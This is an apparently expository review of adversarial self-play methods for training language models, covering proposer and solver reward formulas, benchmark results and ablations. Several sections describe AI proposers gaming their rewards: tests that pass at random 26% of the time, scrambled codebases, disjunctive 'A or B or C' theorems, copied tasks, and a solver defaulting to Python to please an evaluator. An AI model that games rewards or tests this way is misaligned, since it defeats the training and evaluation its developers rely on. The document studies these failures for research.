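In the published formula, each agent's advantage is its reward minus the average for its side in the same episode. All attackers share the reward for an unsafe final output, so this reward cancels out and only differences in formatting remain. If the implementation follows the formula, the attackers learn nothing from causing an unsafe output.

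### PasoDoble: a contest with a cut-off

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Better LLM Reasoning via Dual-Play*, adapted the contest to proposers and solvers in a system called PasoDoble. The proposer and solver begin as copies of the same base model. The proposer reads a passage from a large collection of mathematical text and writes a question with an answer. The solver tries the question six times, and an attempt counts as correct if it matches the proposer's answer. The proposer then earns:

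- 1.1 − solve rate + 0.2 × diversity score, if the solve rate is above 0.2 and the diversity score is at least 0.3
- 0 otherwise

The diversity score is the share of the last 100 questions that don't closely resemble the new one in wording. For a question unlike any of them, the rewards are:

| Matching attempts out of 6 | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
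| 5 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.30 |

Even a question that the solver always gets right gets a higher reward than one it can't solve. A single lucky match gets no reward here, though it would get a high one in Absolute Zero.

The game is only partly zero-sum. Above the cut-off, each extra correct attempt raises the solver's reward by as much as it lowers the proposer's, but the diversity bonus doesn't reduce the solver's reward. At the cut-off, both benefit if the solver improves from one matching attempt to two, because the solver's average reward rises from 0.17 to 0.33 and the proposer's rises from 0 to as much as 0.97. The solver also doesn't train on questions below the cut-off or on those it always gets right.

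Zhang and colleagues checked whether the cut-off removes questions with wrong answers by comparing the proposer's answers with those of a stronger model, GPT-5 mini. The two models agreed on 31% of the questions at or below the cut-off and 73% of the questions the solver trained on. So the cut-off mostly removes questions with wrong answers, though it also discards some hard questions with correct ones. Roughly a quarter of the remaining answers are probably wrong.

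PasoDoble has an online version, which updates both models at every step, and an alternating version. The alternating version trains the proposer for ten steps against a frozen solver and stores the valid questions, then freezes the proposer and trains the solver on those questions for five steps. Rewards fluctuated more in online training, but the 4-billion-parameter model's final scores were similar, at 51.2 online and 50.3 alternating. At this scale, simultaneous updates did not cause the runaway behaviour seen in the xy game.

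Qwen3-4B's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 35.3 to 51.2, but the contest can account for at most 9.7 of those 15.9 points. The 35.3 is the base model's score with four worked examples in its prompt. Before the contest began, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each role on about 2,000 examples written by a 14-billion-parameter model and checked by GPT-5 mini, and the fine-tuned solver already scored 41.5.

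Zhang and colleagues also trained the solver with a frozen proposer. These are the averages for the online version:

| Model | Base (4 examples) | After fine-tuning | Frozen proposer | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 11.7 | 6.0 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.8 | 14.1 | 21.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 21.5 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.8 | 24.6 | 36.1 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.6 | 22.2 | 32.7 | 33.8 |
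| Qwen3-4B | 35.3 | 41.5 | 46.8 | 51.2 |

Training the proposer helped in all six cases, by 1.1 to 4.4 points, and this consistency is good evidence that it matters. But the solver made between about half and nine-tenths of its gain over the fine-tuned model without any proposer training, much as in Absolute Zero.

It is also unclear whether the proposer helped by becoming a tougher opponent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the frozen proposer's weaker results to questions that stop growing in difficulty and diversity. Yet when they had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of a trained proposer's questions from 1 to 5, in the alternating version with Qwen3-1.7B, the average stayed between about 1.8 and 2.2 throughout training. The proposer did become more reliable. The share of attempts that produced a usable question rose from about 15% to over 35%, and the share of correct answers rose from 50%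 to 59%. A proposer that makes fewer mistakes would help a solver even if the two were not opponents.

Another test suggests that part of the gain didn't depend on correct answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, Zhang and colleagues replaced the solver's reward with a coin flip, applied only if the answer was in the right format. The average score was 32.2, compared with 38.3 for the full system and 24.6 for the fine-tuned model. When the coin flip applied regardless of format, the average fell to 0.8.

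PasoDoble's accuracy plateaued rather than collapsing. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 45% to about 63% on one benchmark in the first 120 steps, then fluctuated between 61% and 67%. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with R-Zero, which peaked after three rounds, and attribute the difference to R-Zero training its two models separately. But the alternating version of PasoDoble also trains its models separately and does about as well as the online version, which counts against that explanation. The source of the answers is a likelier cause. R-Zero's labels come from the solver's majority vote, while PasoDoble's proposer can often draw on the passage it is given, and 40% to 50% of its questions were copied directly from the text.

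### Games in which the rules decide the reward

A cut-off on the solve rate only makes bad questions rarer, while games with fixed rules, such as those AlphaZero played, remove them altogether. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game about trading resources. One model plays both sides, and the game program scores a win as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0.

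Qwen3-4B's average score on eight mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5, although this training included no mathematics problems. When the same model was instead trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model, its average reached 39.7. Gains varied widely between models. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 10.1 points, while a Llama model that had already been instruction-tuned gained 2.0.

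Liu, Yu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not learn. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Training against two fixed language models helped at first and then plateaued. The win rate against one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but the benchmark gains were smaller than in self-play. They conclude that the model had learned to exploit its opponent's habits. Among these studies, this is probably the cleanest evidence that it helps to have an opponent that keeps learning, because only the opponent differs between the runs.

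The self-play model also won between 51% and 52% of its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. This is weaker support, since a model that had stopped learning would also win about half of such games, so the argument depends mainly on the benchmark scores.

Zero-sum self-play can collapse even with a perfect referee. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a model with a plain version of the learning algorithm, it stopped reasoning before its moves. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average on the reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. They call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noisy updates. They report that it happened within 100 steps in one passage of the paper and after 200 in another.

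Their remedy changes the baseline and leaves the reward alone. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win means less from that seat. Suppose first players average +0.4 and second players −0.4. Averaged over both seats, a zero-sum game always comes to exactly zero, so a single baseline for the whole game would subtract nothing. SPIRAL keeps a separate running average for each game and seat:

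- new baseline = α × old baseline + (1 − α) × latest result
- advantage = result − baseline

With baselines of +0.4 and −0.4, a win gives the first player +0.6 and the second +1.4. Responses then stayed between about 1,300 and 1,500 characters, and the benchmark average rose from 40% to 47%.

Three games are a narrow curriculum, and writing more by hand is slow. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new games. Generated games could bring back the problem of bad tasks, so the system limits what their code can do. Each new game fills in a template with fixed code for assigning rewards and hiding information. The generated code determines which moves are legal, what each move does and who has won.

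A program can run without errors and still implement the wrong game. GameSmith therefore has a second model from a different family write its own version from the same description. If the two versions ever disagree about the outcome of a test match, the system rejects the game. It also rejects duplicates. This process produced 26 new games, which together with SPIRAL's three gave 336 variants. Since the games are complete before training starts, neither player can alter them to raise its reward.

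Li and colleagues first trained their models to imitate a 32-billion-parameter model playing these games against itself, and only then used self-play. On 13 benchmarks the averages were:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | Self-play, SPIRAL's baseline | Self-play, GameSmith's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
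| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Most of the improvement came from imitation. Self-play with the better baseline added between 0.3 and 2.8 points. Imitation worked better with more varied games. With the number of recorded games held constant, Qwen3-4B's average rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23.

SPIRAL's baseline worked poorly on this larger collection. Scores peaked early, usually within 40 steps, then stayed well below their starting level for most of the run. This is probably because a running average for each variant needs many plays of that variant, and each of the hundreds of variants came up only a few times.

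GameSmith's baseline gives equal weight to two estimates. The system plays each sampled game five times, and for each play it averages the results of the other four from the same seat. It also predicts the result from the game's rules and size, using what it has learned from all the other games. If the other plays average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the combined baseline is +0.3. The system then adjusts for how favourable each position is. Both sets of runs used the same games and zero-sum reward, so the baseline determined whether self-play kept its gains.

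### What opposition adds and what the rules add

The four main systems combine an opponent with rules about what counts as a valid task or win, and their results reflect both.

| System | What keeps tasks and wins valid | What changed on the opponent's side | Difference it made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | Safety classifier, faithfulness reward | Attacker added to defender-only training | Harmful replies on WildJailbreak fell from 50.5% to 37.2% (14B, with fine-tuning) |
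| PasoDoble | Cut-offs on solve rate and diversity, source passages | Proposer trained instead of frozen | 1.1 to 4.4 points |
| SPIRAL | Rules of three games | Opponent learned instead of staying fixed | Larger benchmark gains and no early plateau |
| GameSmith | Fixed reward code, independently checked games | Self-play added after imitation | 0.3 to 2.8 points |

Adversarial rewards most clearly help to preserve variety and delay plateaus. Self-RedTeam's attacker kept using several tactics only when the defender also learned, and SPIRAL's models kept improving for longer against an opponent that improved with them. In both cases, the fixed opponent had a weakness that it never corrected. PasoDoble and GameSmith offer weaker support, because PasoDoble's trained proposer also became more accurate and GameSmith's comparison adds a stage of training along with the opponent.

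The validity rules prevent failures that adversarial rewards would otherwise encourage. Without PasoDoble's cut-off, questions with wrong answer keys would earn the proposer some of its highest rewards. PasoDoble's diversity reward also matters. Removing it lowered Qwen3-1.7B's average score by 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 points for freezing the proposer. In SPIRAL and GameSmith, false difficulty can't arise because the players don't write the tasks. Self-RedTeam mostly avoids false difficulty because real users can type anything, so even a strange prompt is a fair test of a defender, and because a safe reply always exists.

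The strongest results for adversarial rewards come from settings where an opponent has little opportunity to win unfairly. A proposer that writes open-ended questions has more opportunity, because some of its questions have no right answer and there are no fixed rules for identifying them.

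## The case that an adversary can win without teaching

A difficulty reward measures how often the solver fails, not how much it learns. In chess, failure tends to lead to learning, because a player who keeps losing to one trick can learn to counter it. A proposer that writes its own tasks may find a trick with no counter, and can then collect its reward indefinitely while the solver learns nothing. The main argument for adversarial rewards is that an opponent will exploit any shortcut, but that argument fails here because the solver has no way to exploit the proposer's trick.

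Researchers who make this case mostly keep the competition but constrain the proposer. They base its tasks on real material, give each task a quality score, or limit how far training can move the proposer from its starting behaviour. PasoDoble's cut-off on the solve rate is also a mild constraint on the proposer.

### The solve rate that earns the most

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) analyse the problem in their own system, where one 32-billion-parameter coding model plays both roles inside real code repositories. As proposer, it explores a repository, works out how to run the tests, plants a bug, and then deletes or weakens some of the tests that would catch it. As solver, it receives the buggy code and a description of the missing tests, written as code, and must change the program until all the tests pass.

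The system checks each bug before the solver sees it. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough of those must fail once the bug is added, and weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. Every changed file must also contribute to the bug, so the system restores the files one at a time and rejects the bug if restoring one of them fixes none of the failing tests.

The solver typically makes eight attempts, each worth +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise. If s is the measured solve rate, the proposer earns:

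- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −α if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − (1 + α)s otherwise

Wei and colleagues set the penalty α to 0.8. With α at zero, the last two lines would be Absolute Zero's difficulty reward.

The proposer's best target solve rate depends on the number of attempts, G. With eight attempts, a bug that the solver fixes 1% of the time will usually show no successes and lead to the penalty, even though the proposer seems to gain most from a solve rate just above zero. Let p be the true chance that one attempt succeeds.

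1. The formula 1 − (1 + α)s also gives the correct reward at s = 1, which is −α. If it held everywhere, the proposer's average reward would be 1 − (1 + α)p, because s equals p on average.
2. The formula is wrong only at s = 0, where it gives 1 instead of −α. That is too high by 1 + α. All G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G, so on average the formula overstates the reward by (1 + α)(1 − p)^G.
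3. Subtracting this amount gives the true average:

expected reward = 1 − (1 + α)(p + (1 − p)^G)

The proposer does best where p + (1 − p)^G is smallest. Since α doesn't appear in that expression, a larger penalty doesn't move the best solve rate. Setting the derivative to zero gives p = 1 − G^(−1/(G − 1)), which is about 0.26 for eight attempts and 0.17 for sixteen. (Wei and colleagues put the optimum for eight at around 0.2.) With α = 0.8 and eight attempts, the expected rewards are:

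| True solve rate | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.68 |
| 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 0.26 | 0.37 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | −0.35 |

The proposer's reward is highest for tasks the solver completes about a quarter of the time. If the proposer reaches that rate by finding real weaknesses, the solver has something to learn, but the reward is the same if the proposer reaches it some other way.

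### Two ways to hold the solve rate there

The most direct trick is a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time. No repair changes the odds, so the proposer gets its best expected reward whatever the solver does. Game theorists call this a dominant strategy. The obvious safeguards only make the trick more elaborate:

- If a test must give the same result every time, it can compute its "random" number from the text of the solver's code. Each repair then passes or fails consistently, but which repairs pass is still luck.
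- If the original program must pass, the test can recognize that program and let it through.
- If the proposer can't alter the tests, it can make the program itself fail at random, then scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find the cause.

Wei and colleagues add in a footnote that scrambling the code is not technically a dominant strategy, because the solver could still change the result by breaking the program further. Doing so would lower the solver's own reward, so its best response is to leave the code alone.

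Their own system restores the original test files before each check, which blocks the simplest form of the trick. But the proposer can still edit the program, and it also writes the script that runs the tests.

A solver trained with GRPO would get a signal from such a bug, but not a useful one. If two of eight equally poor repairs pass by luck, the update makes the solver more likely to write repairs like those two. Over many bugs, these updates should roughly cancel out.

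A proposer with less freedom can settle on one kind of task and keep adjusting its difficulty. Wei and colleagues call this tunnel vision. Their example is long multiplication, where the proposer can add digits until the solver fails often enough. Chaining steps together works the same way:

| Solver's accuracy on one step | Steps needed for a solve rate of about 0.26 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6 |
| 90% | 13 |
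| 99% | 135 |

The solver becomes more reliable at that one step, but it can't improve forever, and the proposer can keep its reward at the maximum without proposing any other kind of task. In software, the proposer could disguise one type of bug more and more thoroughly. Wei and colleagues note that Absolute Zero has the same weakness, and its interpreter would accept such tasks, since each has a correct answer.

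Changing the target solve rate doesn't remove either strategy. If the reward peaked at a solve rate of one half, the proposer would just write a fairer coin flip or a shorter chain. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) starts from a reward of that shape and warns that training on it alone often produces ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. Its proposer therefore earns the difficulty reward only for tasks that pass a separate quality filter.

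Wei and colleagues' main remedy is to limit the self-play, because more of it brings the players closer to perfect play. That is the aim in chess, but in the bug game perfect play by the proposer is the failure. They recommend keeping the proposer close to the behaviour its instructions produce at the start, while letting it learn to pass the checks and roughly judge difficulty, and basing its tasks on large and varied real material, such as code repositories or documents. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language, because two agents can communicate efficiently in ways that no person would understand.

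Both strategies are theoretical. Wei and colleagues suggest that even a superintelligent proposer might miss them if it didn't know how the game worked.

### What happened to the bugs in practice

Wei and colleagues instead observed degeneration in the other direction. When they simply asked the proposer to introduce bugs, it tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. The reward should have discouraged this, since a bug that every attempt fixes earns −0.8.

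Telling the proposer to remove large pieces of code produced stronger bugs, because the solver had to work out what the missing code did. Combining that instruction with one to undo selected changes from the repository's history worked best. The system also turned the solver's failed repairs into new bugs, which resemble programmers' mistakes more closely than deleted code does. It did this only once per bug to avoid near-duplicates.

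Over 150 training steps, the model's score rose by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than the same model trained on issues and tests that people had written or selected. Wei and colleagues put the typical standard error of such comparisons at about 2% on SWE-bench Verified, so the overall gain there is much larger than the noise.

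A solver trained only on repairs, using valid and solvable bugs from earlier self-play runs, did worse than the full system. Training only the proposer lowered the model's performance. These results suggest that training both roles is better, but they don't isolate the effect of the opposition between them. Planting a bug involves finding the tests, understanding what they cover and breaking something that matters, so the full system also gave the model practice that repair-only training didn't.

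In another comparison, Wei and colleagues changed only the reward, replacing the difficulty reward with +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't. The proposer then had no incentive to make the solver fail. The original reward was better by a margin they call "slight and largely negligible".

They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy to learn from, and the arithmetic supports this. Moving from a solve rate of 0.15 or 0.40 to the best one raises the expected reward by about 0.13, but at the best solve rate, chance variation across the eight attempts alone gives the reward for a single bug a standard deviation of 0.44.

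This counts against the adversarial view, because an opposing reward added almost nothing. It also makes the warning less urgent for short runs, since a proposer that hardly responds to its difficulty reward is unlikely to learn an elaborate way to exploit it. More attempts per bug or much longer training would give the proposer a clearer signal and a better chance of finding an exploit.

### Language Self-Play: a contest without a cut-off

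Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, ran the contest without a cut-off for impossible tasks. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model writes instructions as the proposer and answers them as the solver, and a learned evaluator scores the answers. The solver's reward is the score, and the proposer's is minus the average score of the answers to its instruction. A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages the proposer from writing meaningless text.

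In some experiments, the game eventually degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". With one evaluator, the solver commonly answered most instructions in Python even when that was clearly unhelpful. Competition failed to correct this shortcut. The proposer could only have discouraged the habit by finding instructions on which Python scored badly, and there are few of those if the evaluator favours Python almost everywhere.

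Kuba and colleagues responded by adding a quality score to both rewards. The original model, which doesn't change during training, rates each exchange from 0 to 7 by answering seven yes-or-no questions. These include whether the instruction is clear, whether the answer covers its core and whether the user would probably like the style. Suppose the answers to an instruction average V from the evaluator and Q from the quality check. The average rewards are then:

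- Solver: V + Q
- Proposer: −V + Q

The two rewards add to 2Q, so the game is no longer zero-sum. The agents still compete over V, but both gain from clear instructions with useful answers. Kuba and colleagues say that training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely".

The published results show a much smaller difference than this account suggests. They give the share of AlpacaEval instructions on which a judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

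| Starting point | Before self-play | Zero-sum | With quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33% | 40.1% | 40.6% |
| Model already trained on instruction data | 40.9% | 40.0% | 43.1% |

(The 33% is what the original model would score against itself, with wins, losses and ties equally likely.)

When training started from the original model, the quality score made a difference of half a point, or about four of AlpacaEval's 805 answers. The second row is better evidence, since zero-sum training made the model slightly worse while training with the quality score improved it. That improvement was largest on open-ended conversational questions, which resemble the instructions the proposer writes, but performance fell on another group of typical chatbot requests.

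The Python episode is also weaker evidence about zero-sum games than it first appears. The evaluator was unreliable for every method Kuba and colleagues tried, including ordinary reinforcement learning on existing data. Higher rewards from it didn't lead to higher AlpacaEval scores. They switched to a different evaluator for the published experiments, so the evidence for their constraint comes mainly from what they saw during development. A better evaluator may have solved much of the problem by itself.

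### Self-Guided Self-Play: hard theorems that don't help

Theorem proving allows a cleaner test. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes a system called Self-Guided Self-Play that works in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. Any proof the compiler accepts is valid, so wrong answer keys and random tests can't explain the proposer's success. The proposer could still succeed by posing theorems that are valid and hard but useless.

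The aim is to prove as many as possible of 3,323 fixed target theorems. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter solver makes eight attempts at every target. For each target the solver has never proved, the proposer writes one related theorem that should be simpler. The proposer's reward is:

(1 − solve rate) × Guide score

The first factor is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. The Guide is a third copy of the starting model. The researchers fine-tuned it to use the right output format and then froze it. It rates how relevant the theorem is to its target (0 to 5), how complex the conclusion is (0 to 4), and whether any assumptions are redundant (0 or 1). Its score is:

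relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

The score can't go below zero, and a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it zero automatically.

Suppose the solver proves a theorem in two of eight attempts, which makes the first factor 0.75. If the theorem has a relevance of 4, a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions, the Guide gives it 7 and the reward is 5.25. If the proposer makes the conclusion a choice between several unrelated statements, the Guide gives it 0, and so the reward is 0 at any difficulty. (The system then rescales the rewards within each batch.)

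Multiplication makes this a stricter constraint than Language Self-Play's, where a hard enough instruction can make up for a low quality score. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* also multiplies the terms of its reward. Its proposer earns nothing for an invalid problem and only a capped reward for a valid problem with incorrect code. Beyond that, the reward depends on how closely the problem's structure resembles those the solver currently finds moderately difficult. The proposer can't raise its reward just by making a problem larger, and this reward did better than one based on the solve rate.

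When the researchers removed the Guide, the proposer's theorems degenerated as the argument predicts. Eventually, over 80% had disjunctive conclusions, of the form "A or B or C", compared with less than 10% of the target theorems. The average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Disjunctions could plausibly earn a difficulty reward because one true alternative makes the theorem provable, while the others make the proof harder to find.

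The proposer without a Guide also produced far more theorems that the solver could train on, but the extra theorems did not help the solver prove more targets.

### How much the constraints helped

The ceiling of the curve fitted to the share of targets solved was 7% higher for the full system than for the best version trained by reinforcement learning on the targets alone. Removing parts of the system gave these results:

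| Version | Theorems based on unsolved targets | Proposer trained | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ceiling of 67.1% |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Ceiling of 65.5% |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse than no Guide, better than training on targets alone |
| No target | No | Yes | No | No better than training on targets alone |

The version with no target is the strongest evidence that an adversary can win without teaching. Its proposer wrote many theorems that the solver found difficult but could sometimes prove, as it was rewarded for doing. Yet the solver proved no more targets than it would have without a proposer. The solver may have learned other mathematics from these theorems, but the researchers measured progress only on the targets.

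The Guide affected the final result much less than it affected the theorems. The full system was ahead throughout training, but the fitted ceilings differ by only 1.6 points. When the researchers refitted the full system's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied by 1.1%, and they advise caution about differences below that. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6%, as much as removing the Guide did. These checks test only the curve's fit, and a second training run could differ by more.

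The 7% advantage over training on the targets alone is a more reliable figure. The full system eventually solved almost 10% of the 1,346 targets that ordinary training never solved, but this comparison somewhat overstates its advantage, because the researchers chose targets that ordinary training had failed to solve and ran the full system for about twice as long.

The researchers also revised the Guide after a long trial, rewriting its instructions to mark down flaws they had found in the generated theorems. The Guide's scoring rules explicitly mention disjunctive conclusions. The results show that the Guide can suppress a known exploit for a whole run, but an unfamiliar one might get a high score. The researchers expect a frozen Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems, because the kind of theorem that helps the solver will change as the solver improves.

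Constraining the proposer doesn't protect against a solver that stops exploring. The researchers tried training the solver with CISPO, which, like GRPO, compares answers within a group. The solver's entropy fell quickly, and it came to prove each theorem either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too. Self-play then had essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without self-play, even though the Guide was still in place.

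The researchers avoided this by training the solver only on correct proofs of theorems it solved at most half the time. Entropy then stayed stable, and the proposer could find theorems of intermediate difficulty.

### What a learning proposer still adds

Freezing the proposer, the simplest way to keep it from learning to exploit its reward, worked worse than training it without a Guide, even though the trained proposer's theorems were mostly contorted disjunctions by the end. The frozen proposer's theorems became too easy as the solver improved, leaving fewer and fewer to train on.

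*Search Self-play* (2025) found the same pattern in agents that learn to answer questions using a search tool. With a fixed proposer, the solver's reward levelled off near 0.9, a sign that it had mastered the available questions. When the proposer trained too, the solver's reward rose and later fell slightly as the questions became harder, but the solver ended up performing better than it did with the fixed proposer.

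These comparisons show that training the proposer helps, but not necessarily that rewarding it for difficulty does. Self-Guided Self-Play's proposer initially wrote theorems in the correct format only 51.5% of the time, and training improved this, so some of its advantage over a frozen proposer may come from more usable theorems. Wei and colleagues' proposer kept changing even when its reward ignored the solve rate, and the solver did almost as well. To separate the two explanations, a study has to keep training the proposer and change only its reward.

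*CompassPlay* (2026) compares the change that a proposed task would make to the solver's weights with the change that a set of reference problems would make. The more closely the two changes point in the same direction, the more the proposer earns. Two tasks with the same solve rate can therefore earn different rewards, which a reward based only on difficulty doesn't allow.

In one experiment, the researchers used Absolute Zero's coding tasks and a 7-billion-parameter model. The average scores were:

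| What the training rewarded | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Solver, and proposer for difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Solver, and proposer for alignment with reference problems | 58.4 | 50.4 |

Here the difficulty reward added about two points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The first row comes from a single run and the others from three each, so even the coding gain is uncertain. The alignment reward also relied on outside data, because its reference set was 32 mathematics problems with known solutions.

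A second experiment used the same 3,323 Lean theorems as Self-Guided Self-Play, but the proposer worked from theorems the solver had already proved. The plain difficulty reward caused no obvious breakdown. After 150 rounds, the solver had proved 2,010 targets with that reward and 2,031 with the best version of the new one. With one run of each, 21 theorems is a small difference, although the solver reached 2,010 with 40% less computing time under the new reward.

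The first version of the new reward could also be exploited. It used the proof of the theorem in the proposer's prompt as the reference, so the proposer could get a high reward by repeating that theorem with different names. By round 75, 96% of its eligible theorems were close copies. Under the difficulty reward, the share of close copies fell below 1% by round 40, probably because the solver can easily prove a theorem it has already proved. The researchers had to multiply the new reward by a novelty score to stop the copying. An adversarial reward can therefore prevent one kind of useless task while encouraging another, and a designer who removes it may need another way to prevent the first kind.

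Many recent systems combine an adversarial reward with other terms. In *J-Zero* (2026), for example, the proposer gets a higher reward when the solver's answers score poorly, but additional terms discourage repetitive or malformed tasks. The paper describes the game as adversarial but not strictly zero-sum.

A quality term in the proposer's reward changes which tasks the proposer writes later, but it doesn't remove the bad ones already written. In Self-Guided Self-Play, the solver can train on a theorem that the Guide scored at zero, as long as the solver finds a proof and the theorem is hard enough. Pu and colleagues instead use a data gate to control which tasks enter the solver's training pool.

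## The case that data filtering matters more than reward design

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu and colleagues argue that stability depends more on the data gate than on how the system scores answers. Training stayed stable under every reward they tried when the gate was strict, but every reward failed on ordinary Python tasks without a strict gate. They conclude that researchers should spend less effort on correcting rewards and more on deciding which tasks to admit.

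### Seven combinations of gate and reward

The experiments follow Absolute Zero's design. One model with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B-Base, plays both roles for up to 700 training steps. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The researchers varied three things:

- **Gate:** A strict gate admits a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every response that the system can parse enters the pool.
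- **Solver's reward:** The solver earns either a grounded reward for matching the interpreter's output or a self-consistency reward for agreeing with its other answers.
- **Proposer's reward:** The proposer always earns 1 − solve rate. If its reward is grounded, the solve rate counts answers that match the interpreter's output. If not, it counts answers that match the output the proposer claimed for its own program.

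Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight possible combinations, then repeated them in a small language that they designed as a control. It has 15 operators, such as addition, maximum and if-then-else, and two integer variables. An accepted expression always gives the same single integer, and the model can't have learned the language before the experiment. These are the accuracies on separate test problems:

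| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| Strict | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
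| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, all the runs with the gate succeeded and all the runs without it failed. The researchers found the same split when they tested the models on predicting inputs and writing code. With the gate on, replacing the true answers with a self-consistency reward lowered the solver's score by only 0.04.

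### Two routes to collapse

Solvers trained on self-consistency collapsed by learning to agree on wrong answers. This failure doesn't require ambiguous programs, since both ungated solvers with this reward also fell well below their starting accuracy in the small language.

Solvers with a grounded reward collapsed only in Python, where the ungated proposer wrote programs with unpredictable outputs. Pu and colleagues say the grounded reward became uninformative on such programs. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why its accuracy fell from 0.14 to 0.002, since a reward unrelated to the answers should push the solver in no consistent direction. The solver may have learned a style of answer that suits unpredictable programs, or the proposer's updates may have damaged the weights the two roles share. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

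### Why a grounded proposer sped up the collapse

In the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver, the solver collapsed into a false consensus in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox", since one might expect a proposer with access to the truth to slow the collapse. They think such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge sooner.

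That explanation fits poorly with their other finding, that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks. Another possible explanation is the difficulty reward. A grounded proposer gets the most reward when the solver's answers are actually wrong, so training steers it towards tasks on which the solver's most common answer is wrong. On those tasks, a self-consistency reward strengthens the error. A proposer that relies on its own claimed outputs would find them less reliably, because some of its claims are wrong. If this is right, the paradox comes from combining an accurate difficulty reward with a solver reward that doesn't depend on correctness.

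It is also unclear how general the effect is. In the small language, the ungated run with a grounded proposer ended at 0.38 accuracy, and the one with an ungrounded proposer ended at 0.18.

### How much leakage training tolerates

Pu and colleagues next tested a leaky gate, which admits each failing program with a fixed probability. Both roles had ungrounded rewards in these runs. The damage appeared in the training data well before it appeared in the test results:

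- With no leakage, the gap between reward and true accuracy was 0.16 late in training, and test accuracy on output prediction was 0.674.
- At 5% leakage, the gap was 0.44, but test accuracy was still 0.668.
- At 20%, test accuracy was 0.651.
- At 40%, it was 0.004.

The model's average on a broader mix of tests did not show the collapse at 40% leakage. It was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313. The average first fell below that value at 70% leakage, the next rate the researchers tried.

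The jump in the gap at 5% looks like a useful early warning, although some of it may come from how the gap is calculated. A leaked program may have no correct output to match, so it can widen the gap even if the solver answers sound tasks as well as before.

A 5% leak can also fill much more than 5% of the pool. The leakage rate is the chance that a failing program gets in, so the share of bad tasks among those admitted also depends on how many failing programs the proposer writes:

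| Proposals that fail the check | Bad tasks admitted at 5% leakage | At 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 17% | 29% |
| 90% | 31% | 64% | 78% |

If leaked tasks lead the proposer to write more failing programs, the pool gets worse even though the gate hasn't changed. Pu and colleagues think this feedback explains the sudden collapse between 20% and 40%.

They also tested whether an established model could tolerate a small leak by training with a strict gate for 150 steps and then setting the leakage to 5%. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of the strictly gated run until step 400, but was 0.420 compared with 0.674 at step 450, and 0.481 compared with 0.686 at step 500.

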